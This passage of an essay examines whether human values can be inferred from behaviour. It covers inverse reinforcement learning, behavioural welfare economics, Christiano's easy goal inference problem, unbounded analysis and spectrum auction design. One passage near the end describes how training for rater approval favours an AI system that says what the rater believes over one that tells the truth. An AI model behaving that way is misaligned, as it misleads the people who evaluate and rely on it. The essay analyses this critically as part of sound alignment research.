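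Even if engineers know exactly what a rater believes, her feedback may not be enough to identify what she values. Suppose she gives 5 points to programs that she believes are both correct and well documented, and none to programs that she believes are neither. The engineers can't tell how much of the 5 is for correctness. If she also gives 2 points to a program that she believes is well documented but wrong, and her score is the sum of the points for each quality, then documentation is worth 2 and correctness 3. Lang and Forré work out in general when the feedback is varied enough to remove this ambiguity.

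They also prove that the engineers' description of her beliefs can include more features than she thinks about, as long as her own features are weighted sums of the ones in the description and the feedback is varied enough to determine all the weights. Including too much detail is therefore safer than including too little. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models as the detailed description, but have only developed the theory.

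### Adding realism one step at a time

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a more realistic model of human planning. Standard IRL methods assume that people plan to the end of a task. Their method assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and a neural network learns how that number changes with the situation. They used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway, and held out some episodes for testing.

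The new method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard one, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. The inferred foresight also correlated with people's answers to questionnaires about anxiety and impulsiveness, so it probably reflects something real about them. But the inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method. Limited foresight may not have distorted the reward function much, in which case the standard assumption was negligible for these tasks, or both methods may share some other error. Kim and colleagues had no independent record of what the participants wanted, so we can't tell from the better predictions which explanation is right.

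Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring what people want. In a version of their example that uses drinks, three customers prefer tea, of whom two order tea and one orders water. Six customers prefer coffee, of whom four order coffee and two order water. An observer tries to infer each customer's preference from their order, but starts by wrongly assuming that half of all customers prefer tea.

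In an accurate human model, a third of coffee lovers and a third of tea lovers order water, so seeing someone order water leaves the observer at their initial 50–50 estimate of which drink that person prefers. In a less accurate model, two thirds of coffee lovers order water. An observer using this model concludes that someone who orders water has a two-thirds chance of preferring coffee, which is correct because two of the three water drinkers prefer coffee. The observer's error about how coffee lovers behave cancels their error about how many people like tea, so correcting only the error about behaviour makes the inference worse.

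Errors can cancel in physics too, but a physicist who corrects only one of them can see from the next measurement that the answer is worse. In value learning, the same kind of correction can improve predictions of behaviour while making the inferred values worse, and researchers won't notice unless they already know what people wanted. They can know this if they pay people to pursue a particular goal, as in the experiment with coloured tiles, but only when the goal is simple enough to set in advance.

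The experiments still give some guidance on which steps are worth taking. Chan and colleagues' observers avoided the worst mistakes with only a rough idea of the bias, but they needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. An observer that allows for short-sightedness, even roughly, has less reason to think that someone rejected the distant prize. If it assumes that she is teaching, it has more reason to think that she avoided the grass on purpose, so that assumption needs to be correct.

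## Whether there is a rational agent beneath the errors

Every simulated person in those experiments had a reward function because the researchers supplied one, but real people may not have one. A physicist who ignores friction is still describing a plane that exists, whereas a researcher who discounts someone's errors assumes that the person has true preferences which the errors obscured. Economists who study biases met this problem before AI researchers did, because they wanted to advise governments on what would make people better off.

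### Correcting choices for mistakes

Economists traditionally judge whether people are better off by asking what they would choose. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) gives the example of a policy that leads a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. To judge whether she is better off, economists ask whether she would pick the salad herself. This method fails when her answer depends on something irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. The median valuation of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Yet both groups faced the same decision: whether to leave with a mug or with money.

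Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent in this way. They usually treat the inconsistency as a mistake and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe the ideal as the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

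Some economists reconstruct a person's preferences by fitting a model that includes the person's biases, then removing the biases. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. They estimate how far the patient exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities, then reset both to the values for a perfectly rational person. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, lists John Beshears and colleagues among the other economists who reconstruct preferences from a model of behaviour.

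This resembles setting the coefficient of friction to zero, except that here it is unclear which valuation is free of error. Suppose the students count a loss 2.28 times as heavily as a gain. Resetting that figure to 1 lowers the selling price to $3.12. Alternatively, suppose people value things they don't yet own at 44% of their true worth. Resetting that figure to 100% raises the other group's valuation to $7.12. Both models fit the results, so the results do not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

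Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. Bernheim points out that economists often define mistakes circularly, as choices that conflict with true preferences, which they then infer from the choices that were not mistakes. He counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. For example, Norma can choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, but she would pick the apples if she looked inside both. An economist using this method discards the first choice and keeps the second.

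If the remaining choices still conflict, the economist doesn't try to resolve the conflict. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, the economist can say only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

### The cafeteria

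The best-known case in this literature is Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, and wants to make the customers "better off, as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who prefers cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front.

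Suppose Joe takes the cake 80% of the time when it is in front and 40% of the time when the fruit is in front. If he otherwise follows Boltzmann's rule with β = 1, the director can work out how much he prefers one to the other, but only after deciding which display distorts his choice.

| What the director assumes | What she infers |
|---|---|
| Both displays distort his choice equally, in opposite directions | He prefers cake by 0.5 |
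| Only putting the cake at the front distorts it | He prefers fruit by 0.4 |
| Only putting the fruit at the front distorts it | He prefers cake by 1.4 |

All three assumptions reproduce both percentages exactly. Putting the cake and fruit side by side would give the director one more percentage but also one more unknown, which is how far that arrangement distorts his choice. However many arrangements she tries, she has one more unknown than observations. She has to assume that some arrangement is neutral, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed every observer needs.

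Even a better reasoner than Joe might not know which food Joe really prefers. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. That knowledge determines which he should choose only if there is one correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, and nobody has shown that there is. If there isn't, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he can take it without reasoning badly. He could make his choices consistent by adopting an arbitrary preference for fruit, but that preference would not be evidence of what Joe prefers.

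Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioural welfare economists treat a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. All the known biases make up the shell's psychology, but nobody has explained how the agent inside arrives at its consistent preferences. Some economists might identify this inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking evolved later and mostly helps when fast thinking runs into difficulty, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

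They do accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and it is reasonable to say that they would rather pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by price, independently of what anyone thinks of them, but there is no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

### Defining a mistake without true preferences

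The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that one can sometimes identify a person's real preference without supposing an inner agent. On his view, if Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets eating sugary food, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe regrets the cake when looking at his waistline in the mirror. If he had reached the counter without enough money for cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is when asked.

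Hausman's evidence still has some value. If Joe prefers fruit in the morning, at the doctor's, with friends and after every meal, and prefers cake only at the counter, most people would want a machine that plans his meals to buy fruit. But this conclusion relies on a rule about which of his preferences should count, and that rule needs a defence. Robert Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* paraphrases Sunstein's published reply as the view that people's errors are too obvious and too important for us to wait for a definition of error.

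Bernheim accepts much of the criticism. He thinks people weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they need to, for example to make a choice or answer a question. A man may be worried about money, pleased with his wine and irritated by a mosquito bite without having any overall level of well-being. Bernheim therefore calls true preferences "fictions" that may be useful in as-if models. His method doesn't need them, because it discards choices that rest on factual misunderstandings and accepts whatever inconsistency is left.

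Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel, and poses a dilemma for the other economists. If true preferences are states that people are actually in, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own judgement at the time, which is implausible. If true preferences are only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with the actual person. For example, a woman who knew everything ever published might have no wish to read, but we can't infer from this whether she would enjoy a book now, without that knowledge.

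Thoma proposes starting from what a person currently cares about and asking what would follow from good reasoning. Sugden objects that what people care about also shifts with context, so this starting point may be no more stable than their choices. He accepts Bernheim's verdict on Norma's boxes but disputes a harder case. In an experiment that Bernheim helped run, people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw the final sum or the rate of return. If someone didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation based on the final sum as correct. Sugden replies that the sum and the rate are equally good descriptions of the investment, like descriptions in two languages, and that ordinary investors may not reason by working out a sum and then discounting it.

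One could partly test this by asking people what they expect to receive. If $100 grows at 7% a year for ten years, it becomes about $197. Someone who expects $170, because she has added $7 ten times, is mistaken about a fact, and her low valuation is evidence of that mistake. Someone who expects $197 and still values the two descriptions differently is more like Joe.

The same test separates two kinds of error in value learning. An observer with a clock can establish that the driver on the coast road is wrong about travel times, without assuming anything about an inner agent. Joe has no false belief to correct, because he knows what cake and fruit are and only the weight he gives them changes. It is reasonable for Bernheim and Rangel's method to leave his case undecided, but the director still has to arrange the counter, and her arrangement will affect what he eats.

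### The same dispute in AI alignment

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, applies similar criticisms to methods such as IRL and RLHF. It begins with the limits of human thought. Someone with 20 errands could do them in more than two quintillion orders, which is too many to compare, so people rely on rules of thumb. These produce systematic errors, which a model that treats errors as random noise leaves out. A researcher could add known biases to the model one at a time, but might miss some.

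Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as resource-rational, meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This gives researchers a principle for predicting errors and a reason to give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that it will also narrow down the many combinations of planner and reward that fit the same behaviour. But a resource-rational person still has goals and uses limited thought to pursue them. The model explains the errors better, but it is not evidence that one consistent set of preferences lies beneath them.

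Their second argument is that some values have no common scale. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, an extra $100 for moving would decide it, and it probably wouldn't. The argument draws on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who describes such options as "on a par". A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

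If she leans each way half the time, a machine using Boltzmann's rule will infer that the two lives are worth exactly the same to her. If it then maximises her utility, a difference as small as the price of the flight could determine where it has her live. Chang also holds that an act of will, such as committing oneself to a career, can give a person a reason. If so, the woman may create a preference by deciding, and a machine that decides for her cannot have discovered that preference beforehand.

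Such cases may be common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that conflict with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete.

Researchers could represent the value of each option by a range instead of a single number. An option worth between 3 and 5 is then better than one worth between 1 and 2, but neither better nor worse than one worth between 4 and 6. Adding 0.1 to either of the two overlapping ranges doesn't change that, just as the extra $100 doesn't settle where to live. Bernheim's answer of between $3 and $5 is also a range. Another problem is that a reward function scores one step at a time, so it cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each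 step records what the person promised earlier. Some formal languages can express such wishes directly.

The third argument is that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need them, which is close to Bernheim's view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as the context allows, and then acts. Joe might rate the fruit higher for health and the cake higher for pleasure wherever they are on the counter. The display would affect only how he weighs health against pleasure, and there may be no correct weights for it to distort.

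An observer who sees only Joe's choices would still find it hard to separate these stages. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices may reveal too little about people's values. They suggest that some of the missing knowledge could come from language models, which have learned from human writing how people use words such as "honest" and "healthy".

A defender might say that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences even if they don't. The traditional argument is that people without such preferences can be exploited. Suppose a woman has no preference between her grandmother's violin and a painting, and adding $100 to either doesn't change that. She starts with the violin and $100, swaps both for the painting, then swaps the painting for the violin alone. She agreed to each trade and is now $100 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this simply by never accepting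 something worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second trade, and could still have no preference between the violin and the painting.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use reward functions in some settings. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single number can represent what they want. This fits the success of IRL in Google Maps. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target, the standards that people agree a good assistant should meet. Such an assistant would help the woman understand her two possible lives, but would not pretend to know which was better for her when she cannot rank them herself. A good assistant would still have to infer what she wants, and people would also have to agree on what makes an assistant good.

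### A description, a summary or a standard

Someone who says that Joe has a reward function may mean that it describes a real feature of his mind that the display obscures. The reward function would then be a Galilean idealisation, and psychologists could support the claim by finding a mental process in which the weights on cake and fruit stay fixed across settings. So far they have mostly found processes in which the weights depend on what the person is attending to. If there are no fixed weights, the reward function is what Hoyningen-Huene calls a substitution, like the billiard player's imaginary calculations, and we need a separate reason to expect it to give good results. Physicists who model a real system as having infinitely many particles can at least identify that system, but nobody can identify the state of Joe's mind that his true preference approximates.

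A more modest claim is that the reward function summarises Joe's choices well enough to be useful. Infante and colleagues do not object to this claim, which they call regularisation. They compare it to an economic model in which every worker has one home. Some people have two homes or none, so an economist has to classify them somewhat arbitrarily, but need not claim to have discovered where they really live. The doctor with the unconscious patient could use the corrected survey answers in the same way, as Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes suggest.

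The summary is a negligibility assumption because using it assumes that context changes people's preferences too little to matter for the purpose. Researchers can test this by changing the context and seeing how far the inferred preference moves. If they treat each display in turn as neutral, Joe's preference moves from 0.4 in favour of fruit to 1.4 in favour of cake, so no single number summarises it well. A commuter who will pay $2 to save ten minutes, whichever route the app lists first, passes the test. The test cannot detect an error that is the same in every context, such as the driver's mistake about travel times.

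The reward function could also be a standard that people would accept on reflection. A standard isn't false just because people fall short of it, any more than arithmetic is false because people make mistakes. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, once found that his own preferences broke its rules. Infante and colleagues describe how he imagined the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

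| Ticket drawn | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C | Gamble D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage had preferred A to B, and D to C, as many people do. He saw from the table that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because A and B pay the same on those tickets, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Savage decided he had made an error and changed his second preference to C.

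Savage's theory required him to give up one of the two preferences, but didn't determine which. To decide, he asked himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million, and found that he wouldn't. Someone else could accept the same rules but be willing to make that trade, and so change the first preference instead. Someone could also reject the rules and keep both preferences, because they think certainty is worth something in itself.

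Researchers can test part of this version by explaining an inconsistency to people and seeing whether they want to correct it, and by varying the order and setting of the questions to see whether their answers change. But they have to keep this claim separate from the other two. Sugden (2018), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two interpretations of that phrase. A value-learning researcher could similarly defend a reward function as a standard and then use it as a description. A machine has good reason to buy Joe fruit if he settles on fruit wherever he thinks it over. But if he settles on cake in the cafeteria and fruit at the mirror, his considered opinions conflict just as his impulses did.

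## Solving a version that is too easy first

A researcher can accept that real people lack a tidy reward function and still begin with people who have one, on the grounds that the easy problem has to be solved before the hard one. The researcher makes assumptions known to be too strong, such as human rationality, uses them to solve the problem, and then weakens them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of this strategy unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program could do a task if it had unlimited computing power. His main example is chess.

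### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that seemed to play chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) that a person was hiding inside. He was right, but his reasoning was wrong. He wrote that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows inevitably from the one before, but that no move in chess follows inevitably from the last. He therefore saw no likeness between the Turk and Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and thought one could prove mathematically that a mind controlled the Turk.

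In the original printing in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe added that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a true machine would always win. He thought the principle that let a machine win one game would, if extended, let it win every game.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a machine could play perfectly. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw.

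Nobody could run this program. With about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each side, there are roughly 10^120 possible games. Shannon calculated that a machine examining a million games per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though these numbers give a figure nearer 10^106.

He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good each resulting position is. A queen counts for 9, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with small adjustments for things like freedom of movement. The program picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent will choose the replies that are worst for the program. Shannon kept the perfect program's method and replaced only the exact result at the end of each game with an estimate.

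Forty-seven years after Shannon's paper, in 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the computer evaluated 200 million positions per second. Even at that speed, the perfect program would need about 10^104 years for its first move.

Shannon called Poe's argument from the lost games a non sequitur, because a machine can play chess without playing it perfectly. Poe was partly right about the principle, since a program that searches every game to the end would never lose from a drawn position. But he wrongly assumed that anyone who knew the principle could build the machine.

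### What success and failure show

Shannon's perfect program showed that machine chess was possible in principle and what kind of calculation it required, but not that a good practical program was close.

Failing to solve an easy version can be more informative than solving it. The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2020) explains in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* that removing a limit doesn't force anyone to use the extra freedom, so any solution to the original problem also solves the easier one. For example, anyone who can plan a drive on half a tank of petrol can plan the same drive with unlimited petrol. If nobody can find a route even with unlimited petrol, planning it on half a tank is at least as hard.

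This inference holds only if the assumption makes the problem easier and in no way harder, and if the failure comes from the problem itself rather than from one way of tackling it. As johnswentworth points out, an algorithm that uses unlimited computing power may run into a difficulty that another algorithm avoids.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this reasoning to choose what to work on. In 2015 it said it looked for problems its researchers could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". In one example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Given enough computing power, programmers knew how to find a model that predicts what a machine will observe. They didn't know how to locate the carbon atoms inside such a model, so they couldn't tell the machine which futures contain more diamond. Since the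 goal is simple, the difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

Assuming that people are rational doesn't meet the first condition. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that a rational person can be harder to learn from than a biased one, so a method that fails on perfectly rational people might still work on real ones. Success on rational people shows only that inferring values from behaviour is possible in at least one case.

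### Christiano's easy problem

Christiano makes the stronger kind of argument. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and thinks it remains wide open even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

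Shannon's paper describes a similar table, a dictionary that lists the right move for each of the roughly 10^43 possible chess positions. Someone could fill it in by calculation or by asking a chess master. A machine using the calculated dictionary would play perfectly, but one using the master's would play exactly like the master, blunders included. Because the rules define checkmate, a programmer with enough computing power could find those blunders by calculating which moves threw away a win.

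Like the master's dictionary, Christiano's table lists a choice for every situation, but there is no defined goal, such as checkmate, for judging those choices. To identify a person's mistakes, an observer needs a model of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

1. Any method that can infer what people want from limited data on a real computer would also solve the easy problem.
2. Nobody knows how to solve the easy problem.
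3. So nobody knows how to infer what people want in general, and more data and faster computers will not be enough.

The first premise is sound for methods that rely on what people do and say, because the table contains far more than any real record. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that a record may not determine which action someone prefers. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of her past, but she prefers different actions in each. The paper proves that any procedure based only on the record will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of those worlds, however long the record is.

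The driver's trips on the coast road are such a record, since they look the same whether she likes the coast or thinks the road is faster. The paper notes that reliable statements by the person, or experiments, can distinguish these two cases. Christiano's table includes both, since it lists what the driver would say if asked and which road she would take after seeing the travel times. The observer must still assume that she answers honestly and chooses better when better informed, but these assumptions are much weaker than Boltzmann rationality.

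The first premise is weaker for methods that look inside the brain. A person might have a wish that never affects anything they do or say, even when they are asked about it. This wish would not appear in the table, but a sufficiently good understanding of the brain might reveal it. Christiano accepts that cognitive science could provide an answer, but thinks it more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

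The second premise describes what people have managed so far, and Poe's example shows the risk of relying on that. He couldn't see how a machine could choose a chess move, and concluded that no machine ever would. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the premise more firmly, but only for observers who make no normative assumptions.

A helpful machine might still be possible even if both premises are true. Deep Blue beat Kasparov although nobody knew whether the opening position was a win or a draw. An AI system might likewise avoid disasters by learning which outcomes nearly everyone would find terrible, without learning what kind of city people would most like to live in. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, the machine could try to keep as many of their choices open as possible. That would sometimes give people less of what they want,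 but the machine would need to know less about them.

### When the easy version leaves out the problem

An assumption can make a problem easier by removing the part that someone wanted to understand. Yudkowsky's example is a program that designs a successor meant to keep the same goals. A researcher could assume that the program simulates the successor exactly and checks everything it will do. But this works only if the program is larger than its successor, and the usual reason to build a successor is to get a more capable program. The researcher can restore the difficulty by requiring the program to trust its successor without predicting each of its actions.

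An easy version can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Someone might fill a paper with symbols describing a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", without explaining how to calculate ideal goodness. One test is whether a programmer could write the program for a computer with unlimited power. Shannon's perfect program passes because he defined the value of a position as 1, 0 or −1 and explained how to find it by working back from the end of the game.

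Alex Turner describes a more successful case in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. He was trying to define harmful side effects so that an AI system could avoid them. Assuming unlimited computing power didn't help, so he supposed that someone had written down exactly what people want. Harm could then mean reducing people's ability to get what they want. He later dropped the assumption and proposed penalising the system for changing its own ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This measure doesn't require anyone to know human values, though Turner later acknowledged that it has loopholes.

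Turner could safely assume that he knew what people want because he was not trying to find it out. The rationality assumption should be judged the same way, by whether it presupposes an answer to the question being studied. It is a reasonable simplification for someone studying what can be learned from behaviour when the human model is correct. Skalse and Abate found problems that remain even then, and they would have had more trouble isolating them if they had also been dealing with unknown human errors.

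But when a machine is supposed to do better than the person it learns from, assuming that the person is rational removes the main difficulty. Optimality rules out mistakes, and Boltzmann rationality specifies their form in advance, so the machine no longer has to work out what kinds of mistakes people make, which is the problem Christiano pointed to.

The phrase "true reward function" can also hide the difficulty. In a simulation, it refers to numbers the researcher chose. But for Joe in the cafeteria, who prefers whichever food is at the front, nobody can say what an unlimited computer should calculate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, lists a mathematical definition of good behaviour among the things its plan still needs. ARC would accept "even a slow and impractical one", which would be the counterpart of Shannon's perfect program.

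### Whether the work reaches real systems

Theoretical work on an easy version may never lead back to the real problem. When MIRI published its approach, the commenter Jacob Cannell objected that in fields such as computer graphics, people make progress by testing many approximations and seldom prove anything about them. Another commenter argued that imagining unlimited computing power might draw attention to the wrong questions. The diamond problem, for example, seems to assume a machine with one complete model of the world. A real machine would use several rough models and switch between them, so its designers would face a different problem.

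Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's account, replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because one can leave it unused. That is true but doesn't answer the concern about attention. He made a better argument from the history of expert systems. In the 1970s, programmers built these systems out of hand-written rules, and they could have argued that the world was too messy for anything more principled. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to reason about probabilities in networks of causes, and their method replaced many of the hand-written rules. Cannell answered that it did so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems in most of the others.

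MIRI's historical examples don't settle whether solving an easier version first helps. Shannon's work on chess, Alan Turing's on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's on probability are all successes, and nobody has counted the theories that led nowhere. Soares and Yudkowsky later felt that their past alignment research had failed.

But MIRI's way of sorting problems has held up well. In 2015 it said that people already knew how to make a machine answer questions about pictures or conversations by brute force, if something could score the answers, though practical systems were a long way off. Machines now answer both kinds of question well. MIRI put goals that no such score captures into a separate group, and what people want in general still belongs in that group.

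In their work on value learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop the false assumption that people already know their own preferences, but they still need Boltzmann's rule to learn more than a person's favourite option. They also keep the false assumption that people have unlimited powers of reasoning, and leave people with limited powers to future work.

Engineers already use Boltzmann's rule to train chatbots, so in this field the easy version came into use before anyone had weakened its assumptions enough to fit real people.

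### What language models change

Christiano expected that ordinary progress in AI would produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well, and he wanted to know what else people would need in order to control them. His forecast has largely proved correct, since language models predict many human judgements without anyone having written down a model of human behaviour.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that this undermines much of the older literature. Ten years ago, nobody could convey to a computer what they meant or valued, but people can now do so in plain English, and the post concludes that arguments from before about 2022 need re-examining. In one of its examples, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and a language model correctly infers that it should tell the child to ask their parents. The post also cites an early experiment in which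 people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with human feedback to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times larger.

This is progress on the easy problem. Human writing is full of remarks about mistakes, so a language model can predict that the driver would want to know the other road is faster, without researchers having to list her possible errors by hand. But the post says only that alignment is tractable, not that it has been solved. Users can still trick models into misbehaving, and a model with little long-term memory only has to stay aligned until its context resets.

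The post also says of these systems that "we want much better behavior than we see from humans". Christiano's problem returns here, because a model that predicts human judgements also predicts the mistaken ones. *What Values May an AI Learn?* explains how training can reward a model for repeating those mistakes. Suppose a rater checks 100 answers and is wrong about the facts in five. A system that always tells the truth will get her approval 95 times, while one that always says what she believes will get it 100 times, so training for approval favours the second system.

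The essay uses a simplified system that learns its values from scratch. Current language models start by imitating human reasoning, which the essay says is probably a significant reason they are mostly nice. It also says it is unclear how long this will last as companies do more reinforcement learning.

Developers can tell a language model to value truth above approval, and it will interpret the instruction as they intended. The instruction is still a normative assumption, written in English rather than as a formula. Such an assumption works well for the driver, because almost everyone agrees that she is making a mistake. A language model can also predict that Joe will take the cake at the counter and regret it when he looks in the mirror, and that people will disagree about whether the choice or the regret shows what he really wants. But if the model is going to order his lunch, someone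 still has to decide which of the two it should act on.

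## Designing markets and machines from false models

A machine that orders people's lunch has to work, so it isn't enough for a false model to give its designers insight. Economists and engineers faced the same problem when they designed auctions for perfectly rational bidders, admissions systems for applicants who always answer honestly, and controllers for machines whose properties are all known. Some of these designs worked well in practice, and others failed badly.

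### The American spectrum auctions

Phone companies need licences to use particular radio frequencies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to award most of them after hearings, and later by lottery, until Congress authorised auctions in 1993. Alexandrova and Northcott describe in *Progress in Economics* how economists helped design the auctions. The seven held from 1994 to 1996 raised $20 billion, more than anyone in government or industry had expected. The magazine *Fortune* called the result a triumph for game theory, the mathematical study of how rational players act when the outcome depends on one another's choices.

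The FCC used a new format called the simultaneous multiple round auction. All the licences are on sale at once. In each round, firms bid on whichever licences they want, and everyone then sees the bids and can top them in the next round. The auction ends after a round in which nobody bids. According to LSE's *Learning from each other* (2023), Paul Milgrom, one of the format's developers, was inspired by silent charity auctions rather than a textbook. At a silent auction, guests write their bids on a sheet of paper for each item.

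Game theory supplied reasons for and against each feature. One argument for open bidding is that it reduces the winner's curse. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to any of five firms, which estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. If each firm bids its estimate, the most optimistic one wins and overpays by $20 million. Firms that know about this danger bid cautiously, but if they can see that their rivals also value the licence highly, they can safely bid more. But open bidding also makes it easier for firms to collude. Game theory predicted both effects but not which would be larger.

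The theory gave a clearer reason to sell all the licences at once. A firm may value Minneapolis more if it also gets Chicago, because it can serve customers who travel between them. If the FCC sold Minneapolis first, the firm would have to guess what Chicago would cost. But nobody knew whether bidders could keep track of so many licences, or whether such an auction would end. The designers therefore added rules to keep bidders active. For example, a firm that bid on too few licences in one round lost some of its right to bid in later ones.

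No model covered the whole auction. The available models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and most had only one item for sale, whereas the FCC was selling hundreds of licences to firms that had never taken part in such an auction. The designers also could not de-idealise the models, because nobody could work out what would happen under more realistic assumptions.

### What the laboratory supplied

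Much of the missing knowledge came from Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, who ran small versions of the auction with students. He assigned each student a value for every licence, so he knew what all the bidders wanted.

In one kind of auction, the price rose steadily and bidders dropped out until only one was left. Some students stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. They did this more when they could see that rivals were still bidding. Hiding that information might not be enough, because bidders in the same room could hear the click of a key when someone dropped out. Plott also found that the effect of one rule depended on the other rules and on details of the software. His team therefore had to test each version of the auction as a whole, and again after every significant change.

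In the final trials, students used the FCC's own software. The team then hired the same students to try to derail the auction, for instance by withdrawing bids and starting again. A separate program repeated all the calculations to check the FCC's results. During the first real auction, in July 1994, Plott was on a committee that advised the FCC on when to intervene. He knew from the experiments that the FCC could safely change the time between rounds.

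An auction is efficient if each licence goes to the firm that values it most. Plott could check this in the laboratory, but real firms keep their valuations secret. According to Alexandrova and Northcott, who draw on Guala's work, the experimenters therefore ran laboratory auctions as similar as possible to the real one and compared how prices moved in each. The movements were very similar, and the laboratory prices were efficient, so the experimenters inferred that the real ones were too. Guala's earlier *Building economic machines* (2001) gives a detailed history of the design.

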